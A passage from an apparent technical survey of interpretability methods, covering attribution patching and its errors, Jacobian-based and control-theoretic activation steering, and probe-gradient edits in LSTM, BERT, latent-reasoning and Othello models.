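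Attribution patching estimates the effect of each replacement instead. If an activation is $a$ on the first prompt and $a'$ on the second, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a f \cdot (a' - a)$$

Two forward runs give $a$ and $a'$ for every activation in the network, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. A steering step uses the same derivative but perturbs the activation along the gradient, whereas here the second prompt determines the perturbation.

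Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. It found the most influential activations with less computation than the other approximations they tried, but it missed some of them completely.

One cause is saturated attention. When only one key changes, its attention weight is an S-shaped function of how well that key matches the query. Suppose the replacement lowers the match score from 8 to 0, which lowers the weight from 0.9997 to 0.5. The curve is almost flat at 8, so the gradient there predicts a fall of only 0.003, nearly 200 times smaller than the true fall. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward runs.

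The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a replacement has a direct effect of +1.00 on the output and an indirect effect, through later layers, of −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the linear approximation puts the indirect effect at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, so a 10% error in one part makes the total ten times too small. For two of the neurons that attribution patching missed most badly, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total. The remedy is to repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer to break up the cancellation, and to average the absolute values of the estimates.

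Even with both corrections, Kramár and colleagues use activation patching to check the activations with the largest estimated effects. This exposes false positives but not missed activations, so they also patch random subsets of the remaining activations to put a statistical upper limit on the size of any effect they missed.

When saturation makes the gradient tiny, a small steering step will do little, but a larger one might still have a big effect.

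### Curvature in the layers above

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the size of the error and looked for its source. For a perturbation $\delta$, the true effect is

$$\Delta = \nabla f \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the perturbation's length, provided that $f$ is smooth enough. At the last layer, the curvature term for a log-probability was a simple variance. At an earlier layer, it depends on the whole network above, and Zhang and Wang found that this network curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the perturbed neuron's own activation function. The two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse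 than no correction.

Computing the network's curvature along one direction $\delta$ takes little compute because it doesn't require building the full Hessian $H$. Backpropagation gives the gradient $\nabla f$, and a second backward pass, which differentiates the scalar $\nabla f \cdot \delta$, gives $H\delta$. For large perturbations, one can divide the path into several steps and recompute both the gradient and the curvature term at each, much as PGD recomputes the gradient.

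Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with actual patching of attention heads. The table gives the average absolute error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The model has to identify which of two people received something in the "names" task, give a number larger than an earlier one in "numbers", and recall a fact in "facts".

| Model and task | Gradient only | With curvature | With curvature, five steps |
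|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, numbers | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

In the Pythia case, the perturbation was too large for a single second-order estimate, and the correction increased the error until the path was divided into steps. The result on the factual task is harder to explain. The gradient integrated along the whole path equals the exact effect, so using more steps should eventually remove the error, but five steps barely reduced it. Either the log-probability changes very abruptly somewhere along the path, or something other than curvature contributes to the error.

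They also use the ratio of the curvature term to the linear term to flag estimates that may be inaccurate. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The ratio could also help choose the size of a steering step, because it grows in proportion to the step's length.

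### Using the same Jacobian for different texts

A Jacobian describes a layer's response at one hidden state. If it changed little from text to text, one could compute it once and reuse it. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) tested whether this holds for Gemma-2-2B and built a steering method on the result.

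The study computed 50 Jacobians at each layer, each for the last token of a different prompt. It reduced each Jacobian to its strongest output directions, those along which the layer's response can be largest, and compared these directions between prompts. The similarity score is 1 when the directions and their relative strengths match, and 0 when the directions are at right angles. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle layers. For prompts about the same concept, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers. Results were similar in other models.

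These scores are weaker evidence than they look because the formula uses only the directions in which a layer's output changes and ignores which input perturbations cause the changes. Two Jacobians can score 1 even if they respond to completely different perturbations. The score also doesn't measure how quickly the linear approximation fails as a step grows.

Their steering method, A-LQR, adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from control engineering. It treats the layers as successive moments in time and adds a small correction at each one. The preparation takes four steps:

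1. Run the model on two sets of prompts, such as harmless and toxic ones, and average the last token's hidden states at every layer. Let $\mu_k$ be the distance between the two averages at layer $k$, and $v_k$ the direction from the toxic average to the harmless one, scaled to length 1.
2. Set a target for how far the hidden state should lie along $v_k$. The target is $\lambda\mu_k$, where the user chooses $\lambda$.
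3. Compute each layer's Jacobian at the harmless average. If $x_k$ is the deviation from the target and $\delta_k$ is the correction, then $x_{k+1} \approx J_{k+1}x_k + \delta_k$.
4. Find the corrections that minimise the total cost

$$x_L^\top Q_L x_L + \sum_k \left(x_k^\top Q_k x_k + \delta_k^\top R_k \delta_k\right)$$

The matrices $Q_k$ penalise missing the target, and the matrices $R_k$ penalise large corrections. The solution is $\delta_k = -K_k x_k$, and a calculation that runs backwards from the last layer gives the matrices $K_k$:

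$$K_k = (S_{k+1} + R_k)^{-1} S_{k+1} J_{k+1}$$

Here $S_{k+1}$ measures the total penalty that a deviation at layer $k+1$ leads to, assuming the best corrections afterwards. In one dimension, suppose the last layer doubles a deviation of 1 and both penalty weights equal 1. With no correction, the final deviation is 2 and the total penalty is 4. A correction of −2 cancels the deviation completely, but its penalty is also 4. The regulator applies a correction of −1, which leaves a deviation of 1 and a total penalty of 2.

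While the model writes, A-LQR measures the last token's hidden state at each layer and adds

$$\delta_k = (\lambda\mu_k - v_k \cdot h^{(k)})\, K_k v_k$$

to the output of the next layer. The correction shrinks as the hidden state approaches the target. Its direction $K_k v_k$ never changes, since both factors are fixed in advance, so the method amounts to a steering vector for each layer with an automatically adjusted strength. The Jacobians shape those vectors. The original direction $v_k$ comes from a difference of averages and not from a gradient.

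Skifstad and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the hidden states can stray from a reference path:

$$\lVert x_k \rVert \le \lVert \Phi_{k,1} \rVert \lVert x_1 \rVert + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \lVert \Phi_{k,i+1} \rVert \left( \lVert \varepsilon_i \rVert + \tfrac{c_i}{2} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \right)$$

In this formula, $x_k$ is the deviation from the reference path and $\Phi_{k,i}$ is the product of the matrices $J - K$ from layer $i$ up to layer $k$. The constant $c_i$ is an upper bound on the curvature of a layer. The term $\varepsilon_i$ appears because the averaged hidden states are not a path the network would follow by itself. Each layer adds some error, and later layers shrink it if the corrected network contracts deviations. The curvature error grows with the square of the deviation.

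The bound held at every layer in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B. Its curvature constants were estimated from sampled runs, so the tested version is not a strict guarantee. The bound became looser on unusual inputs, such as Japanese prompts with a reference path from computer code, although tracking stayed stable. The theorem also assumes a controller that reacts to the whole deviation from a fixed path, but the steering rule reacts only to the part along $v_k$, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

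In the toxicity test, each model continued 1,000 prompts five times each, and a separate classifier counted the toxic continuations. A useful comparison is S-PID, a simpler feedback controller that has the same targets but uses no Jacobians.

| Model | Unsteered | S-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.80% | 0.18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.66% | 0.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.60% | 0.12% |
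| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | 0.28% | 0.22% |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed. But on Gemma-2-2B, the text's perplexity rose from 8.95 to 12.26, which means the text was less predictable to another language model and, by that measure, less natural.

The Jacobians seem to help mainly when the target requires a large change. In a separate test on highly toxic prompts, S-PID removed more toxicity than A-LQR at the lower settings of $\lambda$. But S-PID's output became incoherent on most models at $\lambda = 2$, while A-LQR's output kept most of its variety in wording even at $\lambda = 2.5$.

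A-LQR also made answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. On Qwen-2.5-14B, A-LQR raised this score from 53.2 to 76.3 but lowered the MMLU score from 78.8% to 71.7%. On Llama-3-8B, A-LQR scored 63.6 on TruthfulQA and S-PID scored 63.0, a difference well within the reported variation.

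The method slowed Llama-3-8B from 47 to 34 tokens per second on a consumer graphics card. Storing the matrices $K_k$ took 2 GB for an 8-billion-weight Llama model, although the formula suggests that the vectors $K_k v_k$ alone would be enough for a fixed set of concepts. The user must also tune $\lambda$, $Q$ and $R$, and Skifstad and colleagues list sensitivity to these settings as a limitation.

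### Searching for the directions with the largest effect

All the methods so far start with a target, such as a token or a concept. One can also look for perturbations that change a later layer as much as possible and then see what the model does. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* introduced this approach, known as MELBO. It adds one vector $\delta$ to an early layer at every position. In its simplest form, it solves

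$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert = R}\ \sum_t \left\lVert h_t^{(m)}(\delta) - h_t^{(m)}(0) \right\rVert^2$$

where $m$ is the later layer, $t$ runs over the positions in the text and $R$ is the norm budget. The search has to start from a random vector, because the objective is at its minimum when $\delta = 0$ and its gradient there is zero. From the random start, it follows the gradient until it stops improving. Different starts can lead to different vectors, and one can also require each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones.

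If the vector's length $R$ is too small, nothing interesting happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most examples in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, an intermediate value gave fluent text with a different behaviour. Adding random vectors of the same length usually changed only the wording of the original answer, if it changed anything. This suggests that the later layers respond strongly to only a few directions, although the evidence is the researcher's impression, not a systematic count.

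In one test, a vector found with a single arithmetic prompt led Qwen-1.8B-Base to work through calculations step by step. On other problems of the same type, the model's accuracy rose from 11% to 63%.

Power steering replaces this search with a linear approximation. If $J$ is now the Jacobian from the early layer to the later one, the change in the later layer is about $J\delta$, and the objective becomes

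$$\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 = \delta^\top J^\top J\, \delta$$

$J$ stretches inputs most along its top right singular vector. Power iteration finds this vector by starting with a random $v$ and repeatedly replacing it with $J^\top J v$, rescaled to length 1. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the component of $v$ along each right singular vector by the square of the corresponding singular value. If the largest singular value is twice the next one, five rounds multiply the ratio of the top component to the next by 1,024.

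Backpropagation gives products with $J^\top$, and differentiating a backward pass gives products with $J$, so the full matrix is never needed. About five rounds were enough in tests. For one prompt, finding the top 12 directions for every pair of layers in Qwen3-8B took about half an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

The approximation gives $\delta$ and $-\delta$ the same score, even though they can lead to different behaviour, so one should try both. A large change at the later layer may also have little effect on the output. Lower-ranked directions sometimes changed the next-token distribution more than the top one, and some large changes affected only the formatting. As with other hidden-state perturbations, it helped to set the step's length as a fraction of the hidden state's length. A step with a fixed length of 10 made the text incoherent when applied at early layers of Qwen3-8B and had too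 little effect at late ones.

Power steering can nevertheless find directions as useful as MELBO's. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the best vector raised accuracy on a simple arithmetic format from 6% to 90%, again by getting the model to work step by step. The model could already multiply with 97.5% accuracy when asked directly, so the vector probably helped it use that skill. On harder word problems, the same vector lowered accuracy from 79% to 68%. It was also the best of many candidates from 378 pairs of layers, so a typical vector would do worse than 90% on the arithmetic format.

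A Jacobian can also link hidden states to the words a model may produce later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues call their version the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures each activation's average causal effect on eventual outputs across many contexts. Power steering is instead used to find whatever changes a later layer most, usually on a single prompt.

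The representations that the lens picks out form what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that these representations are smaller in magnitude than others but still affect performance on reasoning tasks. For example, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and grammatically but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". If grammar survives without the J-space, the signal for whether a subject is singular or plural probably lies mostly outside it. A lens built from average effects on later words could therefore miss the signal that a gradient for "are" over "is" would capture.

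## Steps along the gradient of a trained probe

A gradient for "are" over "is" starts from the model's output. One can also start from a probe that reads a property, such as grammatical number, from the hidden state itself. The researcher then chooses a label instead of a word. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on many texts, store the hidden states at one layer, and label each one with the property.
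2. Train a probe $q$ to predict the labels from the hidden states, then freeze its weights.
3. On a new text, compute the probe's loss $\mathcal{L}$ for the desired label $y^*$, which need not be the true one, and move the hidden state down the gradient of that loss.
4. Let the model finish its computation from the changed hidden state.

In symbols, the third step is

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\, \nabla_h \mathcal{L}\big(q(h),\, y^*\big)$$

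where $\alpha$ is the step size. One usually repeats it until the probe gives the desired label. Khorasani and colleagues call such methods "gradient-based interventions" and note that they often take their steps with FGSM or PGD.

The backward pass runs only through the probe, so it needs very little computation. But this also means that the model's upper layers have no say in the direction. Suppose $\delta$ is a step of length $\varepsilon$ down the probe's loss, and $f$ is an objective computed from the model's output, such as the margin of "are" over "is". To first order, the step changes $f$ by

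$$\nabla f \cdot \delta = \varepsilon\, \lVert \nabla f \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the step and the model's own gradient. At 90 degrees, the probe's answer changes and the model's prediction stays the same. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that the model will follow the probe, which is why researchers can use it as a test.

The result also depends on the type of probe. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe a long-running disagreement about which type to use. Neural networks are nonlinear, so they may store a property in a form that a linear probe can't detect. A more flexible probe can detect it, but may also learn to compute the property itself, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model.

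### The smallest change for a linear probe

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes a score $s = w \cdot h + b$ and turns it into a probability $P = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. The gradient of its log loss with respect to $h$ is $(P - y^*)\,w$, where $y^*$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Every step therefore runs along $w$, and recomputing the gradient changes only the step's length.

This makes it possible to calculate the smallest sufficient perturbation directly. Suppose the aim is to lower the probability to $P_0$ or less. The score then has to fall from $s$ to $s_0 = \log\frac{P_0}{1 - P_0}$, which requires

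$$w \cdot \delta \le -(s - s_0)$$

By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as for the margin, $\delta$ must have a length of at least $(s - s_0)/\lVert w \rVert$. The only perturbation of exactly that length that works is

$$\delta = -\frac{s - s_0}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

For example, let $w = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$ and $h = (1, 0)$. The score is 3, which gives a probability of 95.3%. Lowering the probability to 5% requires a score of −2.944, so the hidden state has to move $5.944/5 = 1.189$, to $(0.287, -0.951)$. Changing the first component alone would take a step of 1.981. Repeated gradient steps would end at the same point as the formula if they stopped at exactly 5%.

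The step $\delta$ is perpendicular to the boundary between the probe's two labels, but it can still affect other properties. If a second linear probe has direction $u$, the step changes its score by $u \cdot \delta$, which is zero only if $u$ is perpendicular to the first probe's direction $w$.

### A test on latent reasoning tokens

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) pose this minimisation problem in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* to study a way of reasoning without words. Models usually reason by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. The COCONUT (chain of continuous thought) method replaces those steps with latent tokens. At each latent step, the model takes its final hidden state as the next input instead of converting it to a word. If these vectors contain the reasoning, changing them should change the answer.

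The study fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights on a set of logic problems and compared written reasoning with five latent tokens. A linear probe at each layer detected a concept. The program changed the hidden state only at layers where the probe was accurate and gave the concept a high probability, using the smallest perturbation that brought this probability below a lower threshold.

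One test measured whether a perturbation could change the personality expressed in a model's answers. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o judged to show the intended personality, before and after the perturbation.

| Model | Written steps perturbed | Latent tokens perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26% → 100% | 3% → 3.75% |
| Llama 2 7B | 31.25% → 46.75% | 22% → 17.75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8% → 93.75% | 7.5% → 9.5% |
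| Falcon 3 7B | 22% → 75.25% | 7.5% → 6.25% |

Perturbing every generated token raised the share to 100% in all four models. In a second test, on a safety-related concept, effects were also larger for written steps than for latent tokens, although the gap for Qwen was only about two percentage points.

The personality test provides little evidence about reasoning, because the tone of an answer doesn't depend on a chain of logic. The test is also biased towards the written steps, because perturbing them can change the words the model writes next, and those words remain in its input until it answers.

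Zhang and colleagues also ran a test without a probe, which seems more informative. They gave the models questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, along with reasoning steps generated for other questions. Accuracy fell by 19 to 50 percentage points when the steps were written text, but never by more than 3.4 points when they were latent tokens. So the latent tokens contained little that the models needed for those questions, many of which depend more on recall than on reasoning.

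Zhang and colleagues conclude that latent tokens are placeholders, which somewhat overstates their results, since swapping the tokens still changed the answers to between 8% and 23% of the questions. They acknowledge that they did not establish a formal causal link between the latent vectors and the quality of the reasoning.

### Correcting grammatical number in an LSTM

Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to correct a signal that their two-layer LSTM had stored badly. The LSTM had to choose the right verb form in sentences with at least three words between the subject and the verb. Such sentences are hardest when they contain what linguists call an attractor, an intervening noun with the opposite number to the subject, like "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinets".

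To find out where the errors began, they trained a separate probe for each word position. In sentences that the LSTM later got wrong, the probes were less accurate at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor had appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below chance. This suggested correcting the vectors immediately after the subject.

Each layer has a hidden activation and a memory cell, so the intervention used four probes. The program stopped the LSTM after it had read the subject, computed each probe's error for the correct label, and moved the corresponding vector against the gradient of that error. The LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence without further changes. Giulianelli and colleagues chose the step size of 0.5 by experiment. If the error is the usual log loss, the update is

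$$h \leftarrow h + 0.5\,(y^* - P)\,w$$

The update moves the vector by only $0.05\,w$ when the probe already gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, but by $0.45\,w$ when that probability is 0.1. The method therefore makes large corrections mainly where the stored number looks wrong.

Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences. The nonsense sentences keep the grammar of the originals but use random words of the same grammatical type, so meaning can't help the LSTM find the right verb. The test set has only 41 ordinary sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, so the gains amount to 3 sentences out of 41 and about 18 out of 369.

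In one example, the LSTM gave "suggest" a slightly higher log-probability than "suggests" (−5.70 versus −5.75) as the next word after "An official estimate issued in 2003". The correction changed these to −6.44 and −5.69, so nearly all of the change came from making the wrong form less probable. The log-probabilities of the words in between changed by less than 0.03. Giulianelli and colleagues also found no strong side effects on a small set of other sentences.

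#### Why the correction lasted

The correction took place at a single word but still affected the verb several words later. An LSTM updates its memory cell $c$ at each word $t$ by

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the new content, $i_t$ controls how much of it enters the cell, and the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old content remains. A change to the cell therefore shrinks by the factor $f_t$ at each word. If the gate stays at 0.95, 77% of the change remains after five words, but only 3% remains if it stays at 0.5.

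The gates also depend on the previous hidden activation, so the correction changes them. Giulianelli and colleagues found that probes on later words were more accurate after the correction, including probes on the gates, which they had not edited directly. In some cases, the improvement grew as the sentence went on. Storing the correction can't by itself explain that growth, so the LSTM's later computations probably reinforced the corrected signal.

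#### Why the correct label had to come from outside

The update needs a target, and the probe can't provide a reliable one because it was least accurate on the sentences that the LSTM got wrong. Moving the vector towards the probe's own prediction would have strengthened whichever grammatical number the probe detected, even if it was wrong. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore supplied the correct label for every sentence.

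The higher accuracy shows that the LSTM can use a corrected signal, but it doesn't give us a better language model, because on new text another program would first have to find the subject and determine its number. Even with the correct number supplied, the LSTM got about 6 of the 41 ordinary sentences wrong. The step may have been too small for those, or an attractor may have overridden the correction.

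### Changing how BERT reads an ambiguous sentence

A probe can also represent something more complicated than singular or plural. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used probes for the structure of a whole sentence. They tested ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". If the woman saw only the boy, then the dog alone was falling and the blank needs "was". If she saw both the boy and the dog, it needs "were". Both readings are valid, so the researchers could test whether BERT's prediction would follow whichever structure they put into its hidden states.

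Linguists draw the structure of a sentence as a tree. Tucker and colleagues used one kind of linear probe to predict how deep each word is in the tree and another to predict the distance along the tree between each pair of words. They also added nonlinear distance probes with two and three layers. They trained every kind of probe at each layer of a large BERT model, using 5,000 entries from a collection of sentences with known trees.

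To change a sentence's structure, they computed the probe's loss for one of the two possible trees and adjusted BERT's hidden states to reduce it. They used the Adam optimiser, which divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its size, so components with small gradients move nearly as far as those with large ones, much as in a sign step. They used a learning rate of 0.0001, set no norm budget, and stopped when the loss had not improved for 5,000 consecutive updates. One sentence took less than a minute on a desktop graphics card, and processing 80 together took less than a second per sentence on average.

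For the sentences about the boy and the dog, they measured how BERT divided the probability among "was", "is", "were", "are" and "as". With the three-layer distance probe, using the plural structure significantly raised the probability of the plural candidates, as intended, at layers 6 to 14, among others. At layers 4 to 21, it raised that probability more than the singular structure did. The test used 243 sentences and a significance threshold of 1%.

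Tucker and colleagues found the same pattern in 60 sentences of the form "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran". If the dog scratched the vet, the blank needs a subject such as "she", but if the vet ran, an adverb such as "immediately" fits. Moving the hidden state toward the second structure significantly raised the probability of adverbs at layers 4 to 13. At layers 5 to 19, it raised that probability more than moving toward the first structure did.

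The depth probe produced no consistent change in either set, although it also predicted sentence structure well. The linear distance probe worked, but less well than the nonlinear ones.

#### The question-answering model

They then repeated the experiment on a version of BERT trained further to answer questions by marking a passage in a text. In one set of examples, a sentence such as "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge" was followed by "Who was desperate?" The answer could be both the women and the men or only the men, depending on how the sentence is parsed. A second set asked who had the telescope in sentences such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope". The two sets contained 192 and 144 examples.

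Here the choice of layer affected the answers more than the choice of structure did, and none of the probes had a consistent effect. Yet the trees that the probes predicted from the altered hidden states had the intended structure. Tucker and colleagues suggested that the question-answering model may not use this structural information, but cautioned that their result couldn't prove it.

#### When the probe and the model use different copies

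*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) later offered another explanation for the missing effect. A hidden state may store the same information twice. Suppose both components of $h = (1, 1)$ encode the same property, but the probe reads only the first and the model's upper layers use only the second. The probe's gradient then lies along the first component, at right angles to the model's gradient, so moving $h$ along it doesn't change the output even though the model uses the property.

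To look for such copies, they split BERT's hidden states in half and estimated how much information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), each half contained about a word's depth in the tree.

| Model | First half | Second half | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-word model | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Question-answering model | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

In the question-answering model, either half contained almost everything that the two contained together.

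Their solution was dropout, which sets a random part of the probe's input to zero in each training batch. A probe trained this way can't depend on one copy, because that copy is sometimes missing. It learns to use all of them, so moving the hidden state along its gradient changes all of them. Depth probes, which had shown little or no effect on the masked-word model, had a much larger effect when trained with 40% dropout.

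With the new probes, Tucker and colleagues also found that some fine-tuned models use sentence structure. They improved a question-answering model's performance by adding structural information to its hidden states. The earlier negative result for question answering was therefore probably a false negative caused by the earlier probes.

### Editing the board in an Othello model

These experiments are difficult to score on language, because a sentence rarely has a complete list of correct next words. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) therefore trained a transformer on Othello, a board game in which all the legal next moves can be listed. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

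Their model has eight layers, with hidden states of 512 components. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as "D3, E3". The training data didn't include the rules or the board. On new games, the model's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained a model without the games that began with one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the performance.

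They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer. A two-layer nonlinear probe got only 1.7% wrong after the model's seventh layer. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on a network with random weights, so it could not accurately reconstruct the board from just any encoding of the moves.

#### Repeating the edit at several layers

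To change the colour of a disc, Li and colleagues computed the probe's loss for a board that differed only at that square, then moved the hidden state at the last position down the gradient of that loss. Because the probe is nonlinear, they took several steps and recomputed the gradient each time.

Editing a single layer was not very effective because the hidden states at earlier moves still encode the original board, and later attention heads can bring that information back. In one example, the researchers flipped a disc in the hidden state after layer 5, but after layer 6 the probe again gave its original colour. An LSTM can't recover the original board this way because it doesn't attend to earlier hidden states.

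They therefore edited one layer, ran the next, edited its output, and so on to the last layer. Starting at layer 4, which meant editing five layers, worked best. Starting earlier disturbed layers where the model had not yet formed a reliable representation of the board. Starting near the end left the model too few layers to work out the legal moves for the new board.

The evaluation compares the $N$ legal moves on the edited board with the model's $N$ most probable moves. The error is the number of illegal moves among the model's $N$ plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average error from 2.68 to 0.12.

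Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and the error fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have seen such boards during training, so it must have combined the edited square with the rest of the board much as it does for ordinary positions.

One hidden state encodes all 64 squares, so an edit aimed at one square could change others. A penalty for changes to the other squares was meant to prevent this, but it did not clearly help. When the edits started at layer 5, the error was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, depending on the penalty's weight.

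#### Finding out which squares matter

The same edits can help explain individual predictions. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of a particular move fell. For the model trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always those that made the move legal. For a second model, trained on expert games, many other squares also had large effects, presumably because good moves depend on more of the board.

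This technique can miss squares that matter. If a move traps discs along two lines, changing a disc in one line leaves the move legal because the other line still traps discs. Neither line then appears important, even though the move needs at least one of them.

### Why linear edits are enough

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the nonlinear probe was unnecessary. They studied the same Othello model but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe got up to 99.6% of the squares right, compared with 75% when the labels were black and white.

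Suppose the hidden state contains a number $m$ that is 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and a number $t$ that is 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The disc is black when the product $mt$ is 1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ can separate the two cases, so a linear probe for colour fails, but a nonlinear probe can compute the product.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises the possibility that the nonlinear probes computed the board themselves. The later result suggests that they did a small part of the computation, converting "mine" and "yours" into colours. But the model had already computed who owned each disc, which is harder.

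Nanda and colleagues edited the model's representation of the board by adding the linear probe's direction for the desired label to the hidden state at every layer. The table compares this method's average errors with those from gradient steps through a nonlinear probe.

| Edit | No edit | Nonlinear probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

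Nanda and colleagues' single addition is a gradient step, because the probe's direction for a label is the gradient of that label's score. They contrast it with the repeated gradient steps of Li and colleagues, and they showed that the method needs neither a nonlinear probe nor a recomputed gradient.

They also found signs that the model doesn't always rely on the complete board. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. When few squares are empty, simpler rules may be enough to identify the legal moves. Editing the board still worked in late positions, with an average error of 0.11, so the model was still using it.

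#### Later tests of the Othello result

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned similar board features, which could be matched to the actual board without supervision with up to 99% accuracy. This makes it less likely that the board representation is peculiar to one small transformer, but it doesn't show what effect editing the representation has.

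*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) argues that one hidden state can contain the board even if several layers have to be edited. Editing a single layer also reduced the errors, but by less. The paper attributes this to the model building up the board over several layers and also using it in several layers. One layer can therefore be enough to read the board, although controlling it requires changes to more.

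In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers jointly on ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, a move removes the trapped discs instead of flipping them. Linear probes trained on ordinary Othello could edit the board of the variant nearly as well as probes trained on the variant itself, even though the two sets of probe directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.67, or an angle of roughly 48 degrees.

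So an edit can work even if its direction differs somewhat from the one a matching probe would give. A step at 48 degrees to the matching direction still has two-thirds of its length along it, which may be enough if the step is large. Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers at once, which they warn may be stronger than necessary, and they had not fully optimised the step size.

Linear probes also treat every combination of a square and a label as a separate direction, 192 in all. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe with one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each label. The probe converts the hidden state into a matrix $B$ and scores each combination by

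$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B\, f_c$$

To change a square from label $c$ to label $c'$, they added $r_s (f_{c'} - f_c)^\top$ to the matrix and converted this change back into a perturbation of the hidden state. This probe matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with just over half as many weights. Its weights also closely reproduced the directions of the separately trained linear probes, which suggests that those directions are parts of a more organised representation.

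Edits with either kind of probe reduced the errors to nearly zero, even when Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once by adding the perturbations together. However, they tried all combinations of strengths between 0.25 and 2.5 for every test position. That makes success easier, so the near-zero errors don't show how well one strength fixed in advance would work.

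## Steps along the gradient of the model's own token scores

Probing requires a separate classifier and set of labelled hidden states for each property. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023), which took FGSM and PGD steps against probes, cites as an advantage that these steps work with any differentiable probe, but the researcher still has to choose one. A more serious problem is that the probe's decision boundary may differ from the one the model uses, as it may have done in BERT when the hidden state held two copies of the same information.

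Steps along a probe's gradient also work poorly when the probe is inaccurate. For some properties of Pythia-70M, a very small model, Khorasani and colleagues could train probes to only about 70% accuracy. Steps along these probes' gradients were unstable, and the researchers had to use more of their data to train the probes.

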